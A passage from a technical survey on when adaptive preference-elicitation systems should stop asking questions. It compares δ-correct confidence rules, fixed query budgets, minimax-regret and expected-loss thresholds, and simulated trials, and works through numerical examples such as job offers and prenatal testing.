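The 3.3% error rate is an average over two kinds of respondent. Because the prior favours A, the rate is 1.5% for people who are better off with A and 6.2% for people who are better off with B. The 95% guarantee holds only across a population that the prior describes correctly, and only if the value of r is right.

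### A guarantee that needs no prior

Some designers prefer a guarantee that holds whichever option is better and however reliable the respondent is. A rule is *δ-correct* if, in every case, the system has at most probability δ of stopping and recommending the wrong option. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, study such rules for a system that draws noisy scores for several options and must identify the one with the highest average.

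With unknown reliability, the system knows only that the respondent picks A with some probability p. A is better if p is above 1/2. The usual measure of evidence is the *generalised likelihood ratio*:

Z = ln [ (highest probability of the answers under any p ≥ 1/2) / (highest probability of the answers under any p ≤ 1/2) ]

Suppose nine of the first ten answers are "A". The best-fitting value of p above 1/2 is 0.9, and the best-fitting value at or below 1/2 is 1/2. The answers are 39.7 times as probable under 0.9 as under 1/2, so Z = ln 39.7 = 3.68. With more than two options, the system stops when one of them has a large enough Z against each of the others. Garivier and Kaufmann trace this kind of rule to a 1959 paper by Herman Chernoff.

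If each hypothesis had a value of p fixed beforehand, a likelihood ratio of 1/δ would be enough, however often the system checked the data. For δ = 5% that is a ratio of 20, or a logarithm of 3.0, and the ten answers above would meet that threshold. But here the system picks the best-fitting p after seeing the answers, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. A respondent who answers at random will sometimes give a long run of "A". An ordinary 5% test applied to normally distributed measurements after each of 20 equal batches has about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm, and that chance rises to 100% with unlimited checks.

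The threshold must therefore rise as the answers accumulate. Garivier and Kaufmann prove that, for yes-or-no results, this one is high enough:

threshold = ln(2t(K − 1) / δ)

Here t is the number of results so far and K is the number of options. The factor 2t corrects for fitting p to the results after seeing them. Fitting p to n results this way makes them look at most 2√n times as probable as a suitable forecast fixed in advance would. With two options, the product of their two factors is at most 2t. For K = 2 and δ = 5%, the threshold is 6.0 after 10 results, 8.3 after 100 and 10.6 after 1,000. Multiplying the number of results by ten raises the threshold by the same amount as dividing the allowed error rate δ by ten.

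A much lower threshold, ln((ln t + 1) / δ), equals 4.7 after 100 results and was still more cautious than necessary in simulations. Garivier and Kaufmann have no proof that it is safe, so a designer who wants the guarantee has to ask some questions that are probably unnecessary.

A simpler construction comes from Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*. They treat δ as an allowance for error and spread it over all the looks that the system might ever take. Look number n gets δ / (n(n + 1)). With δ = 5%, the first look gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the infinite series adds up to exactly 5%. The system stops when the share of "A" answers differs from one half by more than:

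√( ln(2n(n + 1) / δ) / (2n) )

At δ = 5%, a respondent must give 20 identical answers in a row before the system can stop. With a known reliability of 0.8 and the prior from the example, two identical answers were enough.

### Small gaps need many answers

After n answers, the respondent's true preference produces an expected lead proportional to n × gap, where the gap is the distance of r from 1/2. Chance typically shifts the lead by an amount proportional to √n. The expected lead clearly exceeds this chance variation only once n is well above 1/gap², so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

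Garivier and Kaufmann also prove a lower limit on the average number of observations that any δ-correct rule needs. They argue that the answers must rule out the nearest possibility in which a different option is best. For a single pair, that possibility is a value of p on the other side of 1/2. At δ = 5%, the limit is 2.65 / d, where d = r ln(2r) + (1 − r) ln(2(1 − r)) is the average evidence per answer against a tie.

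| Reliability | Fewest answers possible on average | Roughly when Wang and Ding's test stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 68 |
| 0.6 | 132 | 860 |
| 0.55 | 530 | 4,100 |
| 0.51 | 13,000 | 137,000 |

With known reliability, the rule needed only 3.7 queries at r = 0.8 because it only had to distinguish 0.8 from 0.2. When r is unknown, the rule must also exclude values just below 0.5, such as 0.499. Under the logistic choice model in the first section, options 1 unit of utility apart gave a reliability of 0.535. Settling that comparison would take more than 1,000 answers on average, or about three hours at 10 seconds each, for a choice that matters a tenth as much as the one between A and B.

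Some of this effort goes to comparing options that have no chance of winning. Wang and Ding run a knockout tournament in which each match tests one pair. In one set of simulations, they kept the best option's lead over the rest fixed and shrank the smallest gap between the losers. Each halving of that gap multiplied the number of comparisons by about 4.6, because the system had to finish matches between nearly equal losers before moving on.

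These figures assume that every answer is independent. That is roughly true when each answer comes from a different person, but someone who sees the same pair 68 times will remember their earlier answers. To use such a rule on one person, a system needs a model that links different questions to the same underlying preferences, and the guarantee then depends on that model.

### When some comparisons cost more than others

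Query cost can affect which questions a confidence rule asks, but not how sure the rule must be before it stops. *Cost-Aware Optimal Pairwise Pure Exploration* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) derives the lowest possible total cost for a δ-correct rule when some options are more expensive to sample. That minimum depends on how much evidence the samples provide per unit of cost. The result applies both to finding the best option and to ranking them all. To find the best of 15 options, a system must confirm 14 relations, each between the winner and a rival. A full ranking also requires 14, but they are between neighbours, so the system must resolve every near-tie in the list.

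*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) applies the same idea to comparisons between language models. A comparison costs as much as generating both replies. In one example, model 1 beats model 2 in 63% of comparisons and model 3 in 65%, while model 2 beats model 3 in 60%. Model 1 costs 4 units to run and the others cost 1 each.

To rule out model 3, the system could compare it with model 1 or model 2. Each comparison with model 1 provides 0.046 units of evidence at a cost of 5. Each comparison with model 2 provides only 0.020 units but costs 2, so it provides slightly more evidence per unit of cost. The best allocation never compares models 1 and 3, but if the system ignored costs, 43% of its comparisons would be between those two. The same calculation would work with reading time in place of computing cost, so a system could rule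 out a long document by comparing it with a short one.

Gharat and colleagues also simulated answers from win rates recorded on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. Taking costs into account saved between 2% and 6%. Replacing the likelihood-ratio stopping rule with one based on confidence intervals saved more, between 4% and 48% across the four tasks, although the estimate of the largest saving is very imprecise. So on most tasks, the choice of stopping rule mattered at least as much as the choice of pairs. However, they set δ at one in ten billion, and the savings could be quite different at the 5% or 1% a designer would normally use.

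Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set a more demanding goal. Given a collection of prompts with two replies each, their system must correctly predict the preferred reply to every prompt. For each pair, it keeps a confidence interval for the difference in utility between the two replies. It drops a pair once the interval excludes zero, and stops when no pairs are left.

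Concentrating on unsettled pairs can save many labels. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a utility difference of 1 and the last has a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs about 100 / 0.1² = 10,000 labels, while one that stops asking about settled pairs needs about 100 + 1 / 0.1² = 200. Zhao and Jun prove the general form of this comparison for the simpler of their two methods.

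The δ-correct method uses earlier answers to choose its queries, but its confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of queries doesn't depend on those answers. So after the last round, it collects a new answer to every query from the main rounds and estimates the preferences from the new answers alone. This restores the guarantee but roughly doubles the number of answers needed.

### When the answers cannot settle the question

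All of this assumes that one option is better. Wang and Ding point out that if the respondent is exactly indifferent (p = 1/2), their test runs forever with probability at least 1 − δ. This follows from the test's guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of "A" answers always stays within the threshold distance of its true value. If the true value is 1/2 and the guarantee holds, the share never gets far enough from 1/2 for the system to stop.

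Every δ-correct rule has this problem, because the probability that it ever stops on a tie is at most 2δ. Suppose p is slightly below 1/2, so that B is better. The system may then recommend A with probability at most δ. Over any finite number of answers, this respondent is almost indistinguishable from an indifferent one, so the system also recommends A to an indifferent respondent with probability at most δ. By the same argument with p slightly above 1/2, it recommends B to an indifferent respondent with probability at most δ.

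If the choice model leaves out ties, a posterior threshold can be reached even when the respondent is choosing at random. Under the model in the A-or-B example, the respondent picks the better plan 80% of the time. If they are in fact tossing a coin, the queries continue until A leads by two answers or B leads by three, which takes six queries on average. The system then reports at least 95% confidence in A (three times in five) or in B (twice in five). This does no harm to the decision itself if the plans are equally good. But it could do harm if the system uses the result to predict other choices, or if the respondent answered at random because they were tired and one plan is actually better.

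A different problem arises when two hypotheses predict the same answers. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility (see the first section). Suppose the system assigns a 60% probability to both plans, A and B, being better than doing nothing and a 40% probability to both being worse, with the same difference in utility between A and B in either case. Every answer to "A or B?" is equally probable under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 1.5 to 1 no matter how many times the system asks. If it can stop only when there is a 95% probability that its recommendation is better than doing nothing, it will never stop asking.

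Under an EVOI rule, the system would stop at once here, because an answer that can't change the posterior can't improve the decision. It would then act on odds of 1.5 to 1. Stopping is right if "A or B?" is the only available query, but the system remains uncertain and may make a bad decision. Repeating the question won't reduce that uncertainty, so the designer has to add a query whose predicted answer differs between the two hypotheses, such as "A or neither?".

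### Ways to make a confidence rule stop

The most common remedy for ties and near-ties is a tolerance, ε. *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (Jourdan, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2023) accepts any option whose average score is within ε of the best. Its stopping rule adds ε to the recommended option's lead over each rival before testing whether the lead is large enough, so even a lead of zero eventually passes. The number of observations is roughly proportional to the sum, over all options, of the smaller of 1/ε² and 1/gap². With ε = 0.1, an option that trails the best by 0.01 adds 100 to this sum instead of 10,000.

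With a tolerance of ε, the system may recommend the second-best option when it could have found the best. The designer also has to choose ε in units of utility, and so can no longer avoid judging what is at stake. A tolerance also doesn't help when hypotheses predict the same answers, unless they differ by less than ε.

Another approach is to let the system conclude that the options are about equal. Suppose it gives a tie a prior probability of 20%. An "A" answer and a "B" answer cancel out as evidence about which plan is better, but together they are evidence for a tie. The probability of getting the two answers in a given order is 0.25 if the respondent is equally likely to give either answer, and 0.16 if the respondent has a preference and a reliability of 0.8. It takes ten such pairs, or 20 evenly split answers, to raise the probability of a tie above 95%.

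A third button labelled "about equal" can be much quicker. If, for example, respondents press it 70% of the time when the options are nearly equal and 10% of the time otherwise, three presses in a row are enough. But a press doesn't show which option is better, respondents differ in what they count as equal, and someone who wants to avoid thinking can press it every time.

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of queries. Wang and Ding give a cap with a guarantee, provided designers know that the best option beats every rival by a gap of at least g. Testing a single pair then takes at most ln(4/δ) / (2g²) answers, rounded up. At δ = 5%, the cap is 25 for g = 0.3, 220 for g = 0.1 and 877 for g = 0.05. The cap also ends tests between two tied options that aren't the best, where the result doesn't matter. But designers rarely know g. Wang and Ding supplied the true value in their simulations,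 and they describe learning such a limit during the session as an open problem. If the real gap is smaller than g, the system still stops at the cap, but the guarantee no longer holds.

### Fixing the number of questions instead

Under a fixed budget, the goal is to minimise the error rate for a chosen number of queries, whereas under a confidence rule it is to minimise the number of queries needed to reach a chosen error rate.

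Budgets are popular for practical reasons. Respondents can know in advance how long the session will take, and an employer can work out the wage bill and schedule the work. The decision to stop also doesn't depend on a posterior that may be wrong. If the system overestimates r, a 95% threshold ends the session too early, but a budget of 40 queries is unaffected. And since the system assesses the evidence only once, at the end, it doesn't need a threshold that rises with the number of looks.

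Fixing the number of questions in advance also makes it easier for annotators to work in parallel. A system that updates after every answer must wait for that answer before choosing the next query. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) fix the number of rounds in advance and collect queries in batches, so that several annotators can answer at the same time.

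The main objection to asking a fixed number of questions is that it wastes answers. Suppose a company buys seven answers for every pair of chatbot replies and goes with the majority. On an easy pair, where each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the majority is wrong 0.3% of the time. Three answers would already have reduced the error to 2.8%, so the other four buy more certainty than the company needs. On a hard pair, where each answer has a 55% chance of being right, the majority of seven is still wrong 39% of the time, which is not much better than a guess.

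How much this matters depends on why the second pair is hard. Under the logistic choice model, reliability is low because the replies are nearly equally good, so choosing the wrong one does little harm and the extra answers might not be worth collecting. A confidence rule would direct most of the effort to those pairs. If the pair is hard because the replies are long or technical, one may be much better than the other, and asking too few questions about it under a fixed budget is a real loss. The purpose matters too. Zhao and Jun argue that a model of human preferences should get fine distinctions right throughout, not merely identify the best reply to each prompt, and on that view near-ties are worth the extra questions.

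### How designers set a budget

A designer can calculate a budget from the smallest gap worth detecting. If that gap is 0.1, so that r is 0.6 or more, a majority vote over 65 answers keeps the error at or below about 5%. The sequential rule with a known reliability of 0.6 averaged 36 answers. Both figures are well below the minimum of 132 in the table because neither rule guarantees an error rate for smaller gaps.

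Theoretical guarantees give a rougher guide. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average utility lost per round. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The bound also grows quickly with the number of features in the preference model, which makes it more useful for comparing different numbers of rounds than for choosing one.

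The available money or patience often sets the budget. The conservative estimate from the pilot studies at Meta is 75 comparisons in about 15 minutes, or 300 an hour. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair quoted for Skywork-Reward-V2, $10,000 buys about 14,000 to 100,000 pairs. That range is too wide for money alone to determine how much the system will learn.

Research on human feedback for language models mostly takes the annotation budget as given. Liu and colleagues describe query selection as a way to learn as much as possible within a limited budget. Zhao and Jun's practical method takes the number of labels as an input. It repeatedly selects the pair whose confidence interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero, and returns its estimate when the labels run out. Their other method would stop by itself, but it requires harder calculations and a limit, known in advance, on how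 predictable any answer can be.

Fixing the number of questions in advance can be a mistake even when money is the real limit. Jourdan and colleagues observe that a good budget or error rate usually depends on quantities that are unknown at the start. In clinical trials, for example, doctors may stop early or find more funding. A standard workaround is to run a method with a small budget, then repeatedly double the budget and rerun it, but each rerun normally discards the earlier observations. Jourdan and colleagues' method instead chooses observations without using a budget or a value of δ, and they prove bounds on its error that hold at every moment. Whoever runs the session can therefore end it at a confidence threshold, when the money runs out, or when the respondent wants to stop.

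## Theory: stopping when the possible loss is small enough

With a regret bound, the system keeps asking until it can show that its recommendation falls short of the respondent's best option by no more than a chosen amount of utility. This limits how much the respondent can lose from a wrong recommendation, whereas a confidence threshold limits only how often the recommendation is wrong.

### Finding the largest possible loss

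Suppose someone has three job offers, each scored for pay and for free time. Offer X scores (10, 0), offer Y scores (0, 10) and offer Z scores (6, 6). The utility of an offer is:

w × pay + (1 − w) × free time

The weight on pay, w, is between 0 and 1. X is worth 10w, Y is worth 10(1 − w), and Z is worth 6 whatever w is. The system has neither the value of w nor a probability distribution over it.

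Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, define the worst case in three steps:

- The *pairwise regret* of one option against another is the most by which the other could be better, over all the preferences that are still possible.
- The *maximum regret* of an option is its largest pairwise regret against any rival.
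- The *minimax regret* is the lowest maximum regret among the options. The system recommends the option that achieves it.

At the start, X has a maximum regret of 10, because if w is 0, Y is worth 10 and X is worth nothing. Y also has a maximum regret of 10, because these values are reversed if w is 1. Z can fall short of the best option by at most 4, so the minimax regret is 4 and the system recommends Z.

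The system now asks "X or Z?". If the respondent picks Z, then 10w is at most 6, so w is at most 0.6. Y's maximum regret is now 2, which occurs at w = 0.6, where Y is worth 4 and the other two are worth 6. Z could still fall 4 short of Y, so the system switches its recommendation to Y. If it then asks "Y or Z?", either answer identifies the best offer.

| Answers so far | Possible w | Maximum regret of X | Of Y | Of Z | Recommendation |
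|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 | Z |
| Z over X | 0 to 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 4 | Y |
| Z over X, Y over Z | 0 to 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 4 | Y |
| Z over X, Z over Y | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Z |

Before each question, the system compares the minimax regret with a tolerance and stops if the regret is lower. With a tolerance of 5, it recommends Z without asking anything. With a tolerance of 3, it stops after the first answer and recommends Y. With a tolerance of 1, it asks both questions.

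Both questions compare the current recommendation with the rival that could beat it by the most. Boutilier and colleagues call this way of choosing questions the current solution strategy. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) notes that further answers can never raise the minimax regret. Each answer only rules out possible preferences, though it may leave the worst case unchanged.

### The case for planning for the worst

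The strongest argument for the rule is that it needs no prior. Boutilier and colleagues point out that reasonable probabilities over the utilities of a wide range of users are hard to obtain, while upper and lower limits are usually much easier. The limit on loss also holds for each respondent, not just on average. If the respondent's preferences are among those still possible, the loss cannot exceed the minimax regret, so the expected loss under any prior over those preferences cannot exceed it either.

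A good average result may not satisfy the person who gets a bad recommendation. Boutilier and colleagues report that this has caused friction with clients who use automated elicitation in procurement. Those clients don't want to miss savings, even if the odds of that are low, and they want a guaranteed limit on how much more they could have saved by answering further questions.

The guarantee covers only the options the system has considered. Boutilier and colleagues could search a car-rental problem with 61.9 billion configurations in 15 seconds because the utilities had a convenient structure. For harder problems, Benabbou and colleagues generate a limited set of promising candidates and stop when the minimax regret within that set is low enough, though an option outside the set could still be much better.

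There may also be no useful limit on the number of questions, though Boutilier and colleagues prove one for a particular strategy. It repeatedly picks the utility parameter with the widest range of possible values and asks whether the true value lies above the midpoint. With n parameters and an initial regret of at most m, the regret is no more than ε after n × log₂(m/ε) queries. For 10 parameters and an initial regret of at most 80 units, 40 queries guarantee a regret of 5 units or less. Their "current solution" strategy focuses on the parameters that matter for the decision, but it has no such guarantee.

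*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of method. The combined method starts with questions that quickly shrink the range of possible preferences, but this stage gives a guarantee only after the answers are in. It then switches to a slower procedure whose expected number of queries has a limit known beforehand.

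The standard objection to minimax regret is that it is too cautious, since a very unlikely preference counts as much as a likely one. Adding an option that the system would never recommend can also change the system's choice between two others. Suppose the respondent has said that they prefer Z to X, so the system recommends Y, and a fourth offer V = (15, 0) is then added. The system doesn't recommend V, because V could be worth nothing when Y is worth 10. But at w = 0.6, V is worth 9, which raises Y's maximum regret to 5 while Z's stays at 4. The system now recommends Z over Y, although the respondent has said nothing new about how they compare the two.

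### A wrong answer makes the guarantee false

The guarantee also assumes that every answer is correct. Suppose the true value of w is 0.9, so X is worth 9, Z is worth 6 and Y is worth 1. The system asks "X or Z?", and the respondent picks Z by mistake. The system concludes that w is at most 0.6, which excludes the true value. It then asks "Y or Z?", and the respondent truthfully picks Z. The system recommends Z with a certified regret of 0, but the true regret is 3.

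More questions of the same kind would not expose the slip. Boutilier and colleagues don't model inconsistent respondents, and they note that their strategies never ask a question whose answer could contradict earlier ones. Skipping such questions saves effort if the respondent is perfectly reliable, but otherwise it removes the chance to discover a mistake.

A long session is likely to contain a mistake. If each answer has a 0.97 probability of being correct, about the highest reliability that the art experts' repeated comparisons implied, the probability that 40 independent answers are all correct is 30%. Many mistakes are harmless because people make them mostly between options they value about equally, but a system that treats answers as exact cannot distinguish these from serious mistakes.

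### Leaving room for errors

One remedy keeps the worst-case approach but widens the range of possible preferences. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives the respondent an error budget. An answer of "Z over X" then means only that X is not better than Z by more than some error, and the errors across all answers can total at most the budget.

With a budget of 3 units, the two answers in the example leave w anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Z's maximum regret is then 3, which is what the respondent with w = 0.9 loses. With a budget of 1, the certified regret is only 1, so the guarantee is still false for this respondent. The designer therefore has to know roughly how large people's errors are, even though the method needs no prior over their preferences.

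*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) instead allows a fixed share of the answers to be wrong by any amount. If one of the two answers may be wrong, w could be anything from 0 to 1, because every value fits at least one of them. The minimax regret then returns to 4, its value before any questions were asked. Vayanos and colleagues criticise this type of allowance as too conservative because it treats large and small errors as equally plausible.

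Repeating questions can restore some precision. If the respondent gives each of the two answers twice, any error counts twice against the budget of 3, and Z's maximum regret falls to 1.5. Repetition doesn't help if, as Zilberstein and colleagues assume, every answer may be wrong by up to a fixed margin. With a margin of 3, Z's maximum regret stays at 3 however many times the respondent gives the same two answers.

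### Expected loss

The other remedy is to use probabilities. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) use EVOI to choose each question but stop when the *expected loss* falls below a threshold. The expected loss is the average regret of the recommendation, weighted by how probable each set of preferences is after the answers so far.

They applied the rule to prenatal testing, where a woman has to decide which test to have, if any, and whether to end the pregnancy after the result. The more accurate of the two tests they considered also carries a higher risk of miscarriage. Their prior comes from the recorded utilities of other women. Calculating the expected loss exactly would mean finding every region of preferences in which each strategy is best, so they estimate it:

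1. Draw one possible set of utilities at random from the posterior.
2. Find the best strategy for a woman with those utilities.
3. Calculate how much she would lose by following the system's recommendation instead.
4. Repeat this many times and take the average.

They use Chebyshev's inequality to decide how many draws are enough. For losses between 0 and 1, it implies that 12,500 draws put the estimate within 0.02 of the true value with at least 95% probability. The computer makes these draws between questions, so they don't add to the respondent's work.

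In the job example, suppose all values of w are equally likely at first. Z is not the best offer if w is below 0.4 or above 0.6. The probability of this is 0.8, and Z then falls short of the best offer by 2 units on average, so its expected loss is 1.6, compared with a maximum regret of 4. If the respondent says that Z beats X and the answer is certainly correct, the system recommends Y. The expected loss of Y is 0.33, compared with a maximum regret of 2.

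Unlike a confidence threshold, the rule also accounts for the stakes. In the example of plans A and B, which differ by 10 units, the expected loss is 10 times the probability of recommending the worse plan, so a threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to 95% confidence. If the plans differed by only 1 unit, the expected loss would start at 0.4 and the system would stop before asking anything.

A prior alone does not protect against slips. Chajewska and colleagues use a prior, but they still treat each answer as a firm limit on a utility and give preferences outside that limit a probability of zero. In the job example, the respondent with w = 0.9 who slips on the first question would still end up with Z and an expected loss of 0. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) describes their approach as more tolerant of errors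 than methods that only narrow the range of preferences. Any such tolerance comes from the choice of questions, most of which are far from the point where the respondent would find it hard to choose.

The system also needs a choice model that allows for errors, so that a wrong answer doesn't permanently rule out the best offer. Suppose each answer has a reliability of 0.8. After "Z over X" and "Z over Y", the probability that Z is the best offer is only 50%, with 25% each for X and Y. The expected loss is 1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system keeps asking. If it repeats "X or Z?" and the respondent now truthfully answers "X", the recommendation changes to X, provided that the errors are independent.

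### Minimax expected regret

Bourdache and colleagues combine this tolerance for errors with the structure of minimax regret. They add normally distributed noise to the difference in utility between the two options, as in the probit model, and update the posterior after each answer. They then replace the worst case in pairwise regret with an average:

pairwise expected regret of x against y = average of max(0, utility of y − utility of x)

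The maximum expected regret of x is its largest expected regret against any single rival, and the system recommends the option with the smallest maximum. In practice, the system calculates expected regret by averaging over a sample of 100 possible sets of weights, which it redraws after every answer.

Minimax expected regret resembles expected loss but can be much smaller. At the start of the job example, Z loses 0.8 on average to X alone and 0.8 to Y alone, so its maximum expected regret is 0.8. Its expected loss is 1.6, because either X or Y may be the respondent's best offer. After the two answers with a reliability of 0.8, maximum expected regret is 0.5 and expected loss is 1. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore end the session if applied to maximum expected regret, but not if applied to expected loss. With n options, expected loss can be up to n − 1 times as large as minimax expected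 regret, so a threshold on minimax expected regret does not cap expected loss at the same value.

Bourdache and colleagues suggest stopping when the minimax expected regret falls below a threshold, such as a percentage of its initial value. However, the algorithm they tested stops when the regret stabilises, or after 15 queries at most. Stable regret means that recent answers have not reduced it much, but it could still be large.

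### Limiting the chance of a large loss

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek limit the probability of a serious loss instead of the average loss. For example, the designer might require at most a 10% probability that the recommended option is more than 5% worse than the best. For each other option, the system calculates the posterior probability that the recommended option is more than 5% worse than that option. It then adds these probabilities and stops asking when the total is at most 10%.

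The total can only overstate the risk, since it counts a case twice if two rivals would both have been much better. This makes the rule cautious when several options are close. The calculation also remains valid when the system chooses questions based on earlier answers and checks the result after each one, whereas the δ-correct rules needed a rising threshold to allow this. But the posterior is only as good as its prior and its assumptions about errors. The rule also limits only how often the loss exceeds 5%, not how large the loss is when it does.

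### A tolerance is not a query cost

Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, describe elicitation as a trade-off between the cost of interaction and the quality of the decision. A loss threshold measures only decision quality, not the cost of the next question or whether the answer would help.

Expected loss equals the value of learning the respondent's preferences perfectly, so the EVOI of any series of questions cannot exceed it. If the expected loss is below the cost of one query, stopping is right. Above that level, the expected loss alone does not determine whether to ask.

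A system with a loss threshold may therefore keep asking when no query is worthwhile. At the start of the job example, with all values of w equally likely, knowing w exactly is worth only 1.6. If the query cost is 2 units, the system should ask nothing, but with a threshold of 1 it will still ask. If the respondent answers at random and the choice model allows for this, the expected loss stays at 1.6, above the threshold, so the system never stops asking.

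A system with a loss threshold may also stop when the expected benefit of another query exceeds the query cost. With error-free answers, the expected loss after the answer "Z over X" is 0.33, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 stops and recommends Y. Asking "Y or Z?" would remove all of that loss. If the query cost is 0.05, stopping loses 0.28 units on average compared with asking.

A threshold avoids one fault of the one-step rule. In the A-or-B example at a reliability of 0.6, the one-step rule stops before the first question. The expected loss at that point is 4, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 continues. It then asks too many questions, because a threshold of 0.5 is here the same as the 95% confidence rule, which took 36 queries for almost no net gain.

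As an alternative, Boutilier and colleagues mention stopping when the cost of another query outweighs the improvement in regret. This rule accounts for the query's cost but can greatly overstate its benefit. In the job example, the second question reduces the minimax regret from 2 to 0. If all values of w are equally likely at the start and the first answer was correct, the same question improves the decision by only 0.33 on average, a sixth as much.

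### Regret that accumulates

Research on online learning uses "regret" for a different quantity. The system makes a series of choices and incurs a loss each time it picks a poor option, such as when a music service plays a song the listener dislikes. *Cumulative regret* is the sum of these losses.

Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) apply this measure to comparisons in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*. Each pair the system shows adds to the regret the average amount by which its two options fall short of the best one. Suppose the respondent in the job example has w = 0.1, so Y is worth 9 units of utility, Z is worth 6 and X is worth 1. The question "X or Z?" adds 5.5 units, because the two offers average 3.5, and "Y or Z?" adds 1.5. The cumulative regret is then 7, although the system has correctly identified Y as the best offer and its recommendation has a regret of 0.

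Cumulative regret is the right measure if the respondent actually experiences every option shown. If the options are only descriptions on a screen, a bad one wastes only the time and effort of answering.

Kayal and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, cumulative regret after T queries grows no faster than √(T × G), where G is the most information that T queries could provide. If G hardly changes, quadrupling the number of queries doubles the limit on cumulative regret and halves the limit on average regret per query. Cumulative regret never falls, so a designer can't wait for it to drop below a tolerance. The limit depends on the number of queries, not the respondent's answers, so it doesn't show whether a particular session has had enough queries.

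Xie and colleagues' guarantee for their index rule uses *simple regret*, which measures only how far the best option tested so far falls short of the best possible option.

Kayal and colleagues also derive how the number of queries needed for a nearly optimal final recommendation grows as the permitted shortfall shrinks. With the constants filled in, this result could help a designer set a fixed query budget before the session starts.

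## Trials of the rules with simulated respondents

Researchers know a simulated respondent's exact preferences, so they can compare the system's recommendation with the best available option and measure how much the respondent lost because the questioning stopped when it did. They can't do this with a real person, whose true utilities are unknown.

### A good recommendation comes before the proof

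Chajewska and colleagues tested their expected-loss threshold on the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women who were considering prenatal diagnosis. They estimated the prior from four-fifths of the women, ran sessions for the remaining fifth, and rotated the groups until they had tested everyone. The questions were about gambles, such as whether a woman would rather have a particular outcome for certain or take a given chance of the best outcome and otherwise get the worst. A computer answered each question from the woman's recorded utilities, without error.

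The risks depend on a woman's age, so the researchers repeated the trial for each possible age. The ranges below cover all ages. Losses are measured on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

| | Looser threshold | Threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Most questions in a session | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
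| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The model contains 108 outcomes, and a conventional interview asks several questions about each outcome it covers, so even nine questions is far fewer than such an interview asks.

The tighter threshold added about four or five questions and reduced the average loss by about 0.01 to 0.025, or roughly 0.005 per extra question. Even 0.005 would be a lot of burden to assign to answering one question, on a scale from the worst outcome to the best, so the tighter threshold was probably the better choice.

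The largest loss at that threshold was more than four times the threshold. This is consistent with the rule, which limits the average loss over all the preferences the system still considers possible. A woman with unusual preferences can lose much more than that average.

The system's estimate of the loss started well above the true loss and usually stayed above it until both approached zero. The rule therefore tended to stop late, which is safer than stopping early. But the prior came from women in the same study as the test cases. In a population with different preferences, the system could underestimate the loss and stop early.

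A regret bound overestimates the loss because it assumes the worst case. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied minimax regret to problems in which a system acts repeatedly and must know how good each action is in each situation. They generated 20 random problems, each with ten situations and five actions, and therefore 50 unknown values. Each query asked whether one of these values was above the midpoint of its possible range, and the simulated respondent always answered correctly.

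With the "current solution" strategy, the system found a near-optimal plan in fewer than 50 queries, or fewer than one per unknown value. Proving that the plan was near-optimal took more queries. Minimax regret fell to zero, which proves that a plan is optimal, after just under 100 queries on average.

So perhaps half of a session was spent proving that the recommendation was good enough. The answers in that half mostly ruled out preferences that the respondent didn't have, and the recommendation barely improved. The system could not have skipped those queries safely, because it can calculate only the worst-case regret, never the true regret. A designer who stops on a guarantee can therefore expect to ask many questions that barely improve the recommendation. That may suit the procurement clients in the previous section, who wanted a guaranteed limit on what they could be missing, but someone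 choosing a flat would probably prefer a shorter session.

The trial also shows that a system can find the best plan with little information about the respondent. At the end of the sessions, the ranges of possible values still had 67.8% of their original total width. The system had asked nothing about most of the values and as many as eight questions about a few important ones. Another strategy, which always halved the widest range, reduced the total width to 15.6% but was slower to reduce regret. A rule that stopped only once general uncertainty had fallen would have kept the better strategy running long after it had found the best plan.

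Regan and Boutilier found the same thing in a more realistic problem, dividing computing resources between two servers. The problem had 900 combinations of situation and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries, which covered only about 12% of the combinations.

The required precision of the result can matter even more than how well the system picks its questions. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated people using assistive robots such as exoskeletons. Each query means trying new settings for about two minutes and comparing them with the previous ones. The trial had no stopping rule. Each of 30 simulated users had a limit of 1,000 queries, and the researchers estimated when the system's error rate in predicting preferences would fall to 10%.

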